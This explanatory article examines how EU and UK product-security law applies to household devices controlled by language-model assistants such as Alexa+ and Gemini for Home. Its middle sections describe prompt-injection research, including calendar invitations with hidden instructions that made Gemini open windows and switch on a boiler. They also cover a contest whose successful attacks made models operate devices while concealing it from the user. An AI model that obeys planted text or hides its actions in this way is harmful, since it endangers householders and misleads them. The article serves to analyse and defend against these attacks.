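# Consumer IoT security regulation and devices controlled by language models

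## How does a language model come to control a household device?

Consumer Internet of Things (IoT) devices are household products that connect to a network, such as speakers, door locks, heaters, cameras, lamps and vacuum cleaners. For about a decade, people have operated them by voice through assistants that recognised a fixed set of commands. Since 2025, Amazon and Google have been replacing those assistants with language models, which are systems trained on text that answer requests in ordinary language and can issue commands to other software. A model-controlled device is a consumer device whose functions such a model can trigger. Over the same decade, governments wrote security rules for connected products, aimed mostly at the device and its maker. Whether those rules cover the model depends heavily on where it runs and who operates it.

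### One request, step by step

Suppose someone says "lock up, I'm going to bed" to an Amazon Echo speaker, and another company made the front-door lock. The speaker detects its wake word and sends the sound that follows to Amazon's servers, which turn it into text. A routing system then picks a language model for each request, balancing accuracy against speed. Amazon named its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude among the candidates when it launched Alexa+, the language-model version of its assistant.

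The model also needs information about what it can lock. Alexa received this when the householder linked the lock to it, and the lock maker's software sent a description of the device and its functions. Amazon calls this step "discovery" in its developer guide. The model uses the request and the list of devices to infer that "lock up" means the front door, and perhaps the back door too. It then outputs a tool call, a structured command that other software executes.

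The lock maker receives a short message that Amazon calls a directive. It specifies the operation and the device, and includes information that authenticates the customer. According to Amazon's instructions for lock makers, the Lock directive has no other parameters. The lock maker therefore learns that a request to lock the door came from an authenticated customer's account, but not what the person said or how the model interpreted it.

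The directive goes to an "add-on", a program written by the lock maker that runs on Amazon's cloud servers. The add-on checks the authentication and passes the command to the lock maker's cloud, which sends it to the lock. Tuya, a company that supplies smart-home technology to device makers, notes that the product "does not need to know that a command originated from Alexa". The bolt turns, and the lock reports that it is locked, unlocked or jammed. If the bolt takes more than five seconds to turn, the add-on first sends a message that the report will be late. Alexa then uses the report to compose its spoken reply.

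Alexa can control some devices locally, without going through the device maker's cloud, if they support Matter, an industry standard that lets products of different brands communicate over the home network. Amazon (2026) announced in October that the new Echo Dot has a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats. The speaker's chip runs some AI, which Amazon says is for detecting conversation and filtering out background noise, but the large model runs in the data centre.

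Unlocking follows the same path, except that it is off by default and the householder has to turn it on in the Alexa app. Such a setting applies whatever the model outputs, provided ordinary software checks it after the model produces its command.

### What fixed commands did differently

Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described the older method in All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025). Developers had to anticipate the exact phrases customers would use and keep long lists of them, and customers had to remember set wording. The software matched a sentence to a pattern and the pattern to an action, so "lock up, I'm going to bed" would probably have failed unless the householder had saved a routine under those words. Now the developer makes a service's functions available to the language model, which works out which ones a request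 needs.

The lock maker still receives a directive in a standard format and carries it out. A language model can therefore control a lock bought years ago to work with the old Alexa, with no change to the lock, its firmware or its maker's code.

The layers above the directive leave much more room for interpretation. Alexa+ can chain several calls from one request, and since May 2026 users of Google's assistant have been able to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast with one sentence. When it launched Alexa+, Amazon acknowledged that language models can be unpredictable, often give different answers to the same question and sometimes make things up, which may be tolerable in a chat but "not when you're controlling devices in your home". Amazon tried to address this by tying the model's answers to reliable data, but it gave no error rate in its launch account, so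 it is hard to know how well this works.

A request no longer has to come from a person. In May, Google (2026) introduced automations that start when a model identifies something in a camera's images that the householder has described in words, such as "Raccoon near trash bin". These automations can then operate other devices in the home. Alexa+ can visit websites and complete tasks there. Features like these expose the model to material the householder did not write, which creates a risk of prompt injection, where the model follows text placed in that material as if it were an instruction from its user.

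### Four arrangements

For legal purposes, setups differ in who built the model and who connected it to the device. These two distinctions give four arrangements, and a single home can contain all of them.

| Arrangement | Current example | Who built the model | Who connected it to the device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own model | Gemini for Home on a Google speaker, adjusting a Nest thermostat | Google | Google |
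| Licensed model | A Sonos or Bose speaker with Alexa+ inside | Amazon, or Anthropic for some requests | The speaker maker, together with Amazon |
| Cross-brand assistant | Alexa+ switching a Philips Hue lamp | Amazon, or Anthropic for some requests | Amazon and the lamp maker; the householder links the accounts |
| User-connected model | Home Assistant with a chatbot service or a locally run model | Whichever developer the householder picks | The householder |

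Some companies sell a device or assistant that uses a language model they built themselves. Google is the clearest example. Its Gemini for Home was still in "early access" in late November 2026, when Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, reported faster responses to common commands and a fix for a bug that had made the assistant lose context when a user asked it to turn the same lights back on. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists 20 countries where it is available. Joining is voluntary, but a household that has switched cannot go back, and any compatible devices it adds later will also use Gemini. Google will retire the old Google Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, and says Gemini will be available on all of them. The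 number of homes this will affect is uncertain. Google's figure of "hundreds of millions of people" is for users of Google Assistant, not Gemini.

A device maker with a **licensed model** relies on a language model that another company runs as a service. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists Bose, Sonos, LG and Samsung among the companies with Alexa+ in their speakers or televisions. On a Sonos speaker, for example, Amazon runs the part that interprets the request. Amazon's own Echo speakers fit this category only partly. The router sends some requests to Nova, Amazon's own model, and others to Claude, which another company built but Amazon hosts. The arrangement can change from one request to the next, and the customer is unlikely to notice because Amazon tunes every model to have the same Alexa personality.

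**Cross-brand assistant.** One company's assistant controls devices that other companies made, as in the lock example. Amazon names Philips Hue and Roborock, a maker of robot vacuums, as brands whose devices Alexa+ can control. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) reported that the service now comes free with a Prime subscription. Customers can also reach it through an app and the web. Amazon said in October 2026 that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "the new Alexa experiences", and the plural suggests that this figure covers more than one product. Three days later, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) put the users of Amazon's shopping assistant alone at more than 400 million in a year, so Amazon's figure may include many people who have never used Alexa to control a device.

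**User-connected model.** The householder connects a language model to the devices, often through open-source software. The best-known example is Home Assistant, a free program that runs on a small computer in the home and controls devices from many brands. Since June 2024 it has let users give control to a commercial language model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or to one that runs on their own hardware. The user chooses which devices the model can access. Home Assistant gives the model a list of available actions, the model returns a tool call, and Home Assistant executes it. Users can also set Home Assistant to check commands against its own fixed sentence patterns first and send the model only those that don't match. The project estimated in 2025 that about two million households ran Home Assistant, with or without a language model. In this arrangement, the maker of a device such as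 a lock and the company behind the model may each be unaware that the other's product is involved.

### How product security law works

Product law places duties on whoever puts a product on sale. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, defined as whoever makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. A supermarket that puts its brand on a camera from a contract factory is the manufacturer of that camera. Importers and shops have lighter duties, mainly to check that the manufacturer has met its obligations.

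The European Union has the most elaborate system. Its legislators write the requirements in general terms and leave the engineering detail to standards bodies. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard once the EU's Official Journal cites it. A product that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. Before sale, the manufacturer shows that the product complies through a procedure called conformity assessment. For most products the manufacturer does its own tests and paperwork, but for riskier ones an independent body has to examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

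Public authorities check products after they go on the market, which is called market surveillance. They buy samples, demand the technical file and can order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a product.

This approach developed around products that don't change after sale. A kettle that passed its tests in January is the same kettle in June, so regulation can focus mainly on whether it complied when the manufacturer put it on the market. The approach suits software less well because software can change after sale, and newer laws adapt it in two ways. They set a support period, during which the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. EU law also treats a product as new, and requires another assessment, after a "substantial modification", which is a change after sale that affects the product's compliance or intended purpose. Both provisions assume that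 it is possible to say what the product is and who changed it.

### The 2020 baseline: ETSI EN 303 645

Many national rules for household devices are based on EN 303 645, a standard from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. The standard followed a series of attacks on badly protected devices. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, largely by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, and attackers used the devices to knock large websites offline. The British government published a voluntary code of practice with thirteen guidelines in 2018. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard in June 2020, which it revised in 2024.

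The thirteen headings survive. Devices must not share a universal default password. The manufacturer must give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, and must keep the software updated and tell buyers for how long. The other ten cover:

- storing keys and other secrets safely
- communicating securely
- closing interfaces that the device does not need
- verifying that nobody has tampered with the software
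- protecting personal data
- coping with power and network failures
- examining usage data for signs of trouble
- making it easy to delete user data
- making installation and maintenance simple
- validating input data

Some provisions under these headings are mandatory for anyone who claims to meet the standard, and others are recommendations. The standard is voluntary until a law or a label refers to it. Britain based its binding 2024 rules on the first three headings, Australia did the same in 2026, and Singapore uses the standard in its security label.

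The ETSI standard covers the device and its interactions with "associated services", which are digital services that form part of the overall product and that it typically needs to work as intended. The lock maker's app and cloud fit that description. Amazon's assistant fits it less clearly if the lock also opens with a key and the maker's app. The section on input data is the most relevant to the language model's output, but validation mainly checks that data have the right form and range. An unlock command in the correct format from an authenticated account is valid input even if no one in the house wanted the door open.

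The model that produces the command changes often. Google published six sets of release notes in the six weeks from 28 April to 8 June 2026. Some updates change what an existing command does. In a note of 2 March, Google (2026) announced that "turn off the kitchen" would from then on affect only the lights. On 5 May the company announced that it had moved Gemini for Home to a new model, Gemini 3.1, which handles more complex, multi-step requests. The change applied to every lamp, lock and thermostat controlled through Gemini, including those from other brands, and none of their makers had to put a new product on the market. This raises the question of which manufacturer is responsible for what a device does, and for which version, when that behaviour is determined by a service that changes almost weekly and belongs to another company.

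## What goes wrong when a language model controls a device?

Suppose an electric heater comes on at three in the morning. Someone outside the home may have planted an instruction that the language model followed. The model may have misinterpreted the householder's request from the evening before. Or the company that runs the model may have replaced it overnight, so that a familiar request now has a different effect. The heater does the same thing in each case because it receives a valid command from an authenticated account. The legal position differs, mainly because security law deals with exploitable weaknesses, and only the planted instruction clearly involves one.

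### When an outsider manipulates the model

The best-documented attack of this kind is an experiment on Google's Gemini. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested three assistants already in public use: the Gemini web app, the Gemini phone app and Google Assistant. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, which the assistant read when its user asked an ordinary question, such as one about the day's meetings. They demonstrated 14 scenarios on their own accounts. In three of them, the phone app opened the windows of a flat, switched on the boiler, and turned lights on and off, though nobody had tampered with the windows or guessed a password. Other scenarios included streaming video of the user and stealing emails.

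The researchers rated each scenario with a method adapted from the car industry, which combines the worst harm an attack could do with how practicable it is. Practicability reflects the equipment, skill and time an attacker needs, not how often an attack works. They rated opening the windows as critical, and the boiler and the lights as high. The windows got the top score for loss of privacy, since someone could photograph the occupant through the open window, while the danger of burglary scored one step lower, as severe. The researchers report that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk, but the ratings they list put ten of 14 threats in that range, or 71%.

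Nassi and colleagues reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google called them "theoretical" but said it had made dealing with them a high priority. It had added extra confirmations before sensitive actions and software that looks for planted instructions. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reported that the sensitive actions include controlling devices, and that Google said it had fixed the specific flaws.

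Asking users to confirm an action protects them only if they understand what they are approving. ETtoday's *Gemini語音助理爆安全漏洞！智慧家庭設備恐輕易被遠端操控* (2026) describes a later finding by SafeBreach, the security company where one of the calendar researchers works. An outsider's message could lead Gemini to treat a user's "yes" to a harmless-sounding question as consent to something else, such as operating a household device. SafeBreach reported this to Google in August 2025, and Google changed its content filtering in November to reduce the risk.

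### How often current models resist

The broadest evidence comes from a public contest run by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests models by inviting people to attack them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included home automation, and one target action was operating a garage door. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

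Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on an attacker's success in a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could try again after a failure. They also point out that even a low rate matters when an assistant reads thousands of outside items a day.

The contest is especially relevant to Alexa+, which uses both Nova and Claude models. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, 51% worked against Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon may use other versions in Alexa+, but if those versions have a similar gap, an Echo speaker's resistance to manipulation could change from one request to the next.

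Newer models have mostly improved on their predecessors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026. The tests differ, so the table shows the range of results but does not rank the models.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
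| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public contest, per attempt | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public contest, per attempt | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios in a web browser | 0% | The Decoder |
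| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with instructions hidden in content | 3.8% | TechRepublic |

In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it covered, but warned that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The security company PromptArmor describes its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only one known in which an attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded, but that benchmark covers office work. None of these tests involved Alexa+ or Gemini for Home as households use them, with their own filters and confirmations, so their failure rate in homes is unknown.

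There is also little sign so far that criminals are trying this on homes. Google searched archived copies of public web pages for planted instructions and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most looked like the work of individuals experimenting. Forcepoint, a security company, ran a similar search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same attack templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling.

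Google's account mentions no attack on a household device, and no attack outside research seems to have been reported elsewhere. This is weak reassurance, because the calendar attack was delivered through a calendar invitation and Google's search did not cover private calendars or email. Someone who finds a window open may also blame the assistant or a relative before suspecting a stranger.

### When the model gets an honest request wrong

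Researchers study ordinary mistakes by giving models requests in simulated homes. *HomeBench* (2025) includes 100 such homes and more than 170,000 instructions. It covers two kinds of instruction that had been neglected in earlier tests: those that involve several devices at once, and invalid ones, which refer to a device or setting the home doesn't have, such as the brightness of a fan. A model should respond to an invalid instruction by reporting an error, but it may instead operate the nearest match. That is harmless if the match is a lamp, but could be dangerous if it is a heater in a child's bedroom.

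Models did poorly on both sorts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got none of the invalid requests involving several devices right. Missing information doesn't explain this. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces a sample prompt that lists the devices in each room with their permitted settings and includes an instruction to return an error for anything else.

Requests that involve several devices are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a model handles each device correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a five-device request entirely right only about 77% of the time. This accumulation matters more now that assistants encourage people to put several commands into one sentence.

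*SMH-Bench* (2026) suggests that language models now struggle mainly with vague commands rather than simple ones. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices, and it checks the final state of the home as well as the wording of the command. The 13 models tested handled explicit commands and simple questions relatively well, but were unreliable at setting up automations, resolving ambiguous requests, using remembered preferences and keeping track of complex homes. "Turn off the hall light" is therefore a fairly safe request, but "turn off the lamp" is riskier in a house with nine lamps, unless the model asks which one. Models released since June may do better.

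Simulators also leave out mistakes that begin with the microphone, such as accidental activations, in which the speaker reacts as though someone had said its wake word when nobody has made a request. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Google had reduced these activations. *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) reported in late October that the home assistant had been struggling and that Google had issued a major update to help. Outsiders can't work out from these updates how often a household's command goes wrong.

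### When the model changes or disappears

Replacing the language model that controls a home's devices can change the home's security as well as how the devices respond. In the replayed attacks from the Gray Swan contest, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A household switched from the older model to the newer one would have become harder to attack. A new model can also make a home easier to attack, and the makers of the connected locks and heaters would have no direct way of knowing. Even an improvement can disrupt a home if people rely on how the old model understood a particular phrase.

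A model can also suddenly become unavailable. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export-control directive forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch in June. Access returned on 1 July. Anyone who had connected their home to the model through open-source software would have had to choose another model or go back to switches and apps until then. Alexa+ users might notice little in a similar outage, because Amazon can send their requests to a different model.

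For most people, losing voice control would be a nuisance. It could be more serious for someone who can't reach a thermostat or operate a phone and so depends on speech to control the heating.

### Which of these are security defects?

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on the security of connected hardware and software. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit in a product with digital elements. Such a product consists of hardware or software together with its remote data processing. This is processing done elsewhere, using a system that the manufacturer designed or had designed, without which one of the product's functions would fail.

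Manipulation fits the definition of a vulnerability well, because a model's tendency to follow a stranger's text is a susceptibility, and Nassi and colleagues showed that an outsider could exploit it. It is harder to identify which product has the vulnerability. In the calendar study, the weakness lay in Google's assistant and in what Google allowed it to do after reading an invitation. The window motor worked as designed. If different companies make the assistant and the motor, it would be odd to say that the motor has a vulnerability merely because it obeys a properly authenticated command, although its maker might still have chosen to require a further check.

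A misunderstanding between a householder and an assistant is probably a malfunction that the Cyber Resilience Act's security rules don't cover, though the Act's wording leaves some doubt. The Act takes its meaning of "cyber threat" from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, where the term covers any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems or their users. That wording doesn't require malice, so someone could argue that an ambiguous request is a circumstance that harms the user. But the vulnerability must also be one that the threat can exploit, and the Cyber Resilience Act defines an "exploitable vulnerability" by reference to an adversary.

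An error can become a security defect if an outsider can cause it. Suppose an assistant sometimes mistakes background speech for its wake word and then unlocks the door. This is a malfunction if it happens at random during dinner, but a security weakness if someone on the doorstep can trigger it by talking through the letterbox. A manufacturer that receives a complaint about a door unlocking by itself therefore can't classify the fault from the command log alone. It has to find out what caused the command and whether someone else could cause it again, which also affects whether it must report the incident.

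Whether the change or loss of a model is a security problem depends on the consequences and the cause. A replacement model introduces a vulnerability if it is easier to manipulate, but not if it only interprets "turn off the kitchen" differently. An attack that overwhelms the servers and stops the assistant from working is a security problem because the Act requires products to protect the availability of their essential functions. If the provider retires the model or a government orders it offline, nobody has exploited a weakness, and the householder would have to rely on other rules.

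### Is manipulation a flaw in one product or in all language models?

Some would argue that manipulation isn't a product vulnerability, because the weakness belongs to the technology and it makes little sense to blame the maker of a particular speaker. Every model in the Gray Swan contest failed at least once, and one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded it may never be fully solved.

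The Cyber Resilience Act bars manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If susceptibility to manipulation counts as such a vulnerability, and every language model is susceptible, a literal reading could keep every model-controlled device off the EU market. Legislators seem unlikely to have intended this.

However, the Act's definition contains no exception for weaknesses that competing products share. More importantly, a susceptible model can open a window only if somebody has connected it to one. Google decided which outside text its assistant would read, which devices it could operate, and whether it would ask before acting. Google addressed the specific calendar flaws by changing those decisions, without solving prompt injection in general. It had also received the findings through its vulnerability rewards programme, so in practice it handled them like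 other security flaws.

The differences between models also weaken the objection. In the contest, the most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as the most resistant one. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and general ability, which could easily be due to chance, and they think how a developer trains its models matters more. A company's choice of model for a door lock therefore affects the lock's security, even if no available model is immune.

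The reply is weaker for a speaker maker that licenses its model, because the company can't retrain the model and may not learn of a weakness until the supplier announces it. Software companies have a similar problem when a code library shared by thousands of products has a flaw, and the law still expects each company to deal with it. But a patch can usually remove a library flaw, while the defenses against prompt injection so far only make attacks succeed less often. There is a strong case for counting manipulation as a vulnerability, but it is much less settled how much of that vulnerability a manufacturer may knowingly leave in a product. The Act ties its security requirements to a risk assessment, which should allow some remaining risk, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate.

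### Honest mistakes and general product safety

If a misunderstanding is not a vulnerability, the main fallback in the EU is the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. It covers consumer products where no more specific EU safety law deals with the risk, and it still applies to risks that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover. Businesses may sell only safe products, meaning those that present no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The manufacturer must analyse the risks before sale and keep technical documentation. If the product later proves dangerous, the manufacturer must correct the problem, warn consumers, inform the authorities and, where necessary, withdraw or recall the product.

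Several factors in that analysis apply to a heater controlled by a language model. The manufacturer must consider how other products might affect its own, including separate items meant to determine or change how its product works. It must also consider any learning or predictive functions, and protection against outside interference where such interference could affect safety. Given the benchmark results, a company that advertises its heater as compatible with Alexa can hardly call a misheard or misinterpreted command unforeseeable. The company may need to design the heater so that it does not start a fire if switched on at the wrong time in an empty room.

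The regulation protects health and safety, so it does little for someone whose assistant only wastes electricity or turns the lights off during a film. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a front door left unlocked overnight, because any injury would come from an intruder. Its application to a cloud-based assistant is also less certain than to a speaker or a heater, because it defines a product as an "item" for consumers and does not mention software. When one company's assistant misreads a request and another company's heater acts on the mistake, the heater's maker may have the clearest safety duty, although only the assistant's provider can correct the misreading.

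## Does the UK product security law cover the language model?

The British law on connected consumer products only partly covers a cloud-hosted language model. A company that sells a smart speaker usually has to accept reports of security problems in the model it uses, and sometimes has to publish how long it will provide security updates for the model. The third requirement, on passwords, applies only to the device and the software on it. None of the three requirements obliges anyone to make the model resist manipulation.

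The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* places duties on businesses and lets ministers set security requirements. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations 2023* contain those requirements. The regime took effect on 29 April 2024.

### Which products and businesses the law covers

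The 2022 Act applies to "relevant connectable products". A product qualifies if it can connect to the internet. A product without its own internet connection can also qualify if it can link directly to one that has a connection. If it uses something like Bluetooth for that link, it must also be able to connect to at least two products at once. Wi-Fi speakers, locks, heaters and cameras all qualify.

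The 2023 Regulations exclude electric vehicle charge points, medical devices, approved smart meters, most road vehicles and some products for Northern Ireland. They also exclude desktop computers, laptops, and tablets that can't use a mobile network, unless the maker designed them exclusively for children under 14. The exclusion for computers matters because a householder may well run a local language model on one. Selling only to businesses does not guarantee an exemption. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) gives the example of a camera that one company sells only to businesses while another distributor offers the same model to consumers.

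Manufacturers have the most duties. They must meet the security requirements and supply each product with a statement of compliance. If they learn of a possible "compliance failure", they must investigate it. If the failure is real, they must take reasonable steps to fix it and stop further sales, tell the regulator and their trade customers, and keep records for ten years. Importers and distributors may not supply a product that lacks its statement or that they know or believe fails the requirements. They must contact the manufacturer when they discover a failure.

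A company that only provides a language model doesn't fit any of these roles, because it doesn't put a connectable product on sale. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* suggests that Britain might extend the regime to standalone software in a later phase.

### The software each requirement covers

Passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user. Manufacturers can't number the unique passwords in sequence or base them on public information, and may derive them from serial numbers only with sound encryption or a similar technique.

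Under the **reporting** requirement, the manufacturer must publish at least one contact for security problems and state when anyone who reports a problem will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates.

**Update periods** must have a published end date, which the manufacturer may later extend but not shorten. The Regulations set no minimum length.

Schedule 1 of the Regulations defines the software for each requirement separately:

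| Software | Passwords | Reporting | Update period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-installed on the product when the customer receives it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can receive security updates |
| Not pre-installed, but must be installed on the product for all the intended purposes that rely on its hardware or software | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can receive security updates |
| Used "for, or in connection with" any of the manufacturer's intended purposes | No | Yes, except for smartphones and tablets with a mobile connection | Only if a manufacturer developed it or had it developed, and it can receive security updates; same exception |

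A model in a data centre is not installed on the speaker, so it can only come under the last row. If the same model ran on the speaker's chip from the day of sale, it would count as pre-installed and all three requirements would apply.

The last row depends on the manufacturer's "intended purpose", which the Regulations define by what the manufacturer says about the product, including on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. A marketing claim can therefore increase how much software the manufacturer has to cover.

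### Applying the wording to the four arrangements

Google sells its speakers as a way to use Gemini, so in the **own model** arrangement the model is software used for an intended purpose, and the reporting rule applies. Google also developed the model, which meets one condition of the update rule. The other condition is that the software can receive security updates, meaning those that protect or improve the product's security. Google changed its filters in response to reported attacks, so it would be hard to argue that its assistant can't receive them. Still, the rule's wording fits a device's firmware better than a service that changes almost weekly, and the government's guidance for businesses, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, does not discuss cloud services.

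The two rules apply differently to a licensed model. If Sonos advertises Alexa+ on a speaker, Sonos's published contact has to take reports about Alexa+, even though only Amazon can repair it. The update rule probably doesn't apply to Alexa+, because Amazon developed it for its own business and not on behalf of Sonos. Sonos could then publish an end date for the speaker's updates without telling buyers how long the software that interprets their requests will be updated. Amazon's own Echo uses both Nova, which Amazon developed, and Claude, which it didn't, so the update rule might cover the model that handles one request but not the model that handles the next. Amazon would struggle to rely on this distinction if a regulator treated Alexa+ as a single piece of software.

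For a cross-brand assistant, whether the law covers the model may depend on the device's packaging. A lock maker that prints "works with Alexa" on the box has made control through Alexa an intended purpose of the lock, so its security contact should accept reports about Alexa as well as the lock. If the maker never mentions Alexa, it has a much better argument that it doesn't have to accept those reports. In both cases the update rule covers the lock maker's own add-on but not Amazon's model, since Amazon doesn't manufacture the lock.

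As the manufacturer of the Echo, Amazon has separate duties for its model, but a household can also use Alexa from a phone without an Echo. The last row of the table excludes smartphones. This would have mattered in the calendar experiment, where the researchers opened the windows through the Gemini phone app. Google's duties as a seller of phones cover pre-installed software, but not a cloud model that the phone uses.

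The law covers the **user-connected model** least. A lock maker that has never advertised chatbot control has no duty regarding a chatbot that the householder connects, and the chatbot company has sold no device. If the householder runs a model on a laptop, the laptop is exempt. But a business that sells a ready-made hub with Home Assistant on it is the hub's manufacturer, and any software already on the hub counts as pre-installed. If the business also advertises chatbot control, the reporting rule should extend to the chatbot.

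### How a compliant speaker could still obey planted text

A speaker's maker can meet all three requirements even if a planted calendar invitation can make the assistant open a window, as in the experiment on Gemini. The speaker would ask its owner to choose a password during setup. The maker's website would give an email address for security reports, promise a reply within five working days and a monthly status update after that, and list 31 December 2031 as the end of security updates. The statement of compliance would be in the box.

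Most of the Act's other protections then don't apply either. A "compliance failure" is a breach of one of the security requirements, and an assistant that follows planted text doesn't breach any of them. The maker therefore has no duty under the Act to investigate, fix the weakness or warn anyone, and the regulator can't use the Act to order a recall. If a researcher reports the problem, the maker's published timetable applies to its replies, but the reporting requirement doesn't require a fix or set a deadline for one.

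A foreign label can make compliance even less informative about the model. Since 4 December 2025, a product with a valid label from Singapore's scheme, or a basic label from Japan's, has automatically met all three British requirements and the need for a statement of compliance. Kanishka Narayan, then the responsible minister, told MPs that both schemes build on EN 303 645, the ETSI standard, and guarantee at least equivalent security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025). That may well be true of the device, but a manufacturer that relies directly on the ETSI standard must apply it to all the software in the table. The Regulations attach no such condition to the labels, so a labelled speaker complies whether or not anyone considered its cloud model.

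### What Britain left out of the ETSI standard

The Regulations refer to only four provisions of the 2020 version of EN 303 645: two on passwords, one on reporting and one on the update period. They don't require secure communication, safe storage of secrets, validation of input data or any of the standard's other protections.

Some of these would help with model-controlled devices. Someone who stole the credentials an assistant uses to operate a lock could send the lock commands without deceiving the model. The password rule doesn't help, because it expressly excludes cryptographic keys and the keys that identify a user or program to another company's software. The standard's sections on communication and stored secrets address this risk more directly.

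Even the full standard probably wouldn't have stopped the calendar attack, because an ordinary command to open a window would pass validation. Its section on examining usage data could be more useful, since it is unusual for a window to open just after a question about meetings. The government also has a code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which deals with models more directly but is voluntary.

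### How well manufacturers comply

The best evidence on compliance is a government survey from before the law came into force. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), commissioned by the science department (DSIT), surveyed 33 of the 394 manufacturers it identified and compared their answers with public information about 70 companies.

| Requirement | Manufacturers that said they already met it for all products | Evidence from public information |
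| --- | --- | --- |
| Passwords | 17 of 33 | 32 of 70 at least partly compliant |
| Reporting | 19 of 33 | 24 of 70 compliant |
| Update period | 9 of 33 | No clear information for 34 of 70 |

These figures may overstate compliance, because some companies refused to take part for fear of revealing that they didn't comply. On the other hand, at least 85% of those surveyed expected to meet each requirement by the deadline, so compliance today could be much higher. The survey included no question about how manufacturers treat a cloud-based assistant, but many were unsure about simpler matters, such as whether the law covered products that connect by Bluetooth.

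The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law. It can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it, and ignoring such an order is a criminal offence. The maximum fine is £10 million, or 4% of worldwide revenue for companies with revenue above £250 million. A further fine of up to £20,000 can apply for each day the breach continues. Baker McKenzie notes that these penalties are far higher than British product safety law usually allows.

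There is little public sign that OPSS has used these powers. It groups the enforcement actions it has published since October 2025 under construction products and product safety, and has no separate heading for product security. Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS delivery report 2025-2026* (2026) reports that the regulator resolved more than 14,000 cases of all kinds in the year, mostly through advice and support, and is expanding its work on connected products and AI-enabled technologies. It mentions no fine under the 2022 Act. OPSS may still have issued one, and companies may have corrected problems after private advice, but manufacturers have little past enforcement to guide them on the harder questions of scope.

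### Is a short list of requirements enough?

A short list of requirements has advantages. An inspector can buy a speaker, try its factory password and look for the reporting contact and update date on the maker's website, without access to the speaker's source code. Manufacturers told DSIT's researchers that the requirements were generally straightforward, apart from the update period, and that they liked the government's decision to start with a few. The list also addresses a common form of attack. The same publication cites findings by Kaspersky, a security company, that cracking weak passwords was one of the two most prominent ways to infect connected devices.

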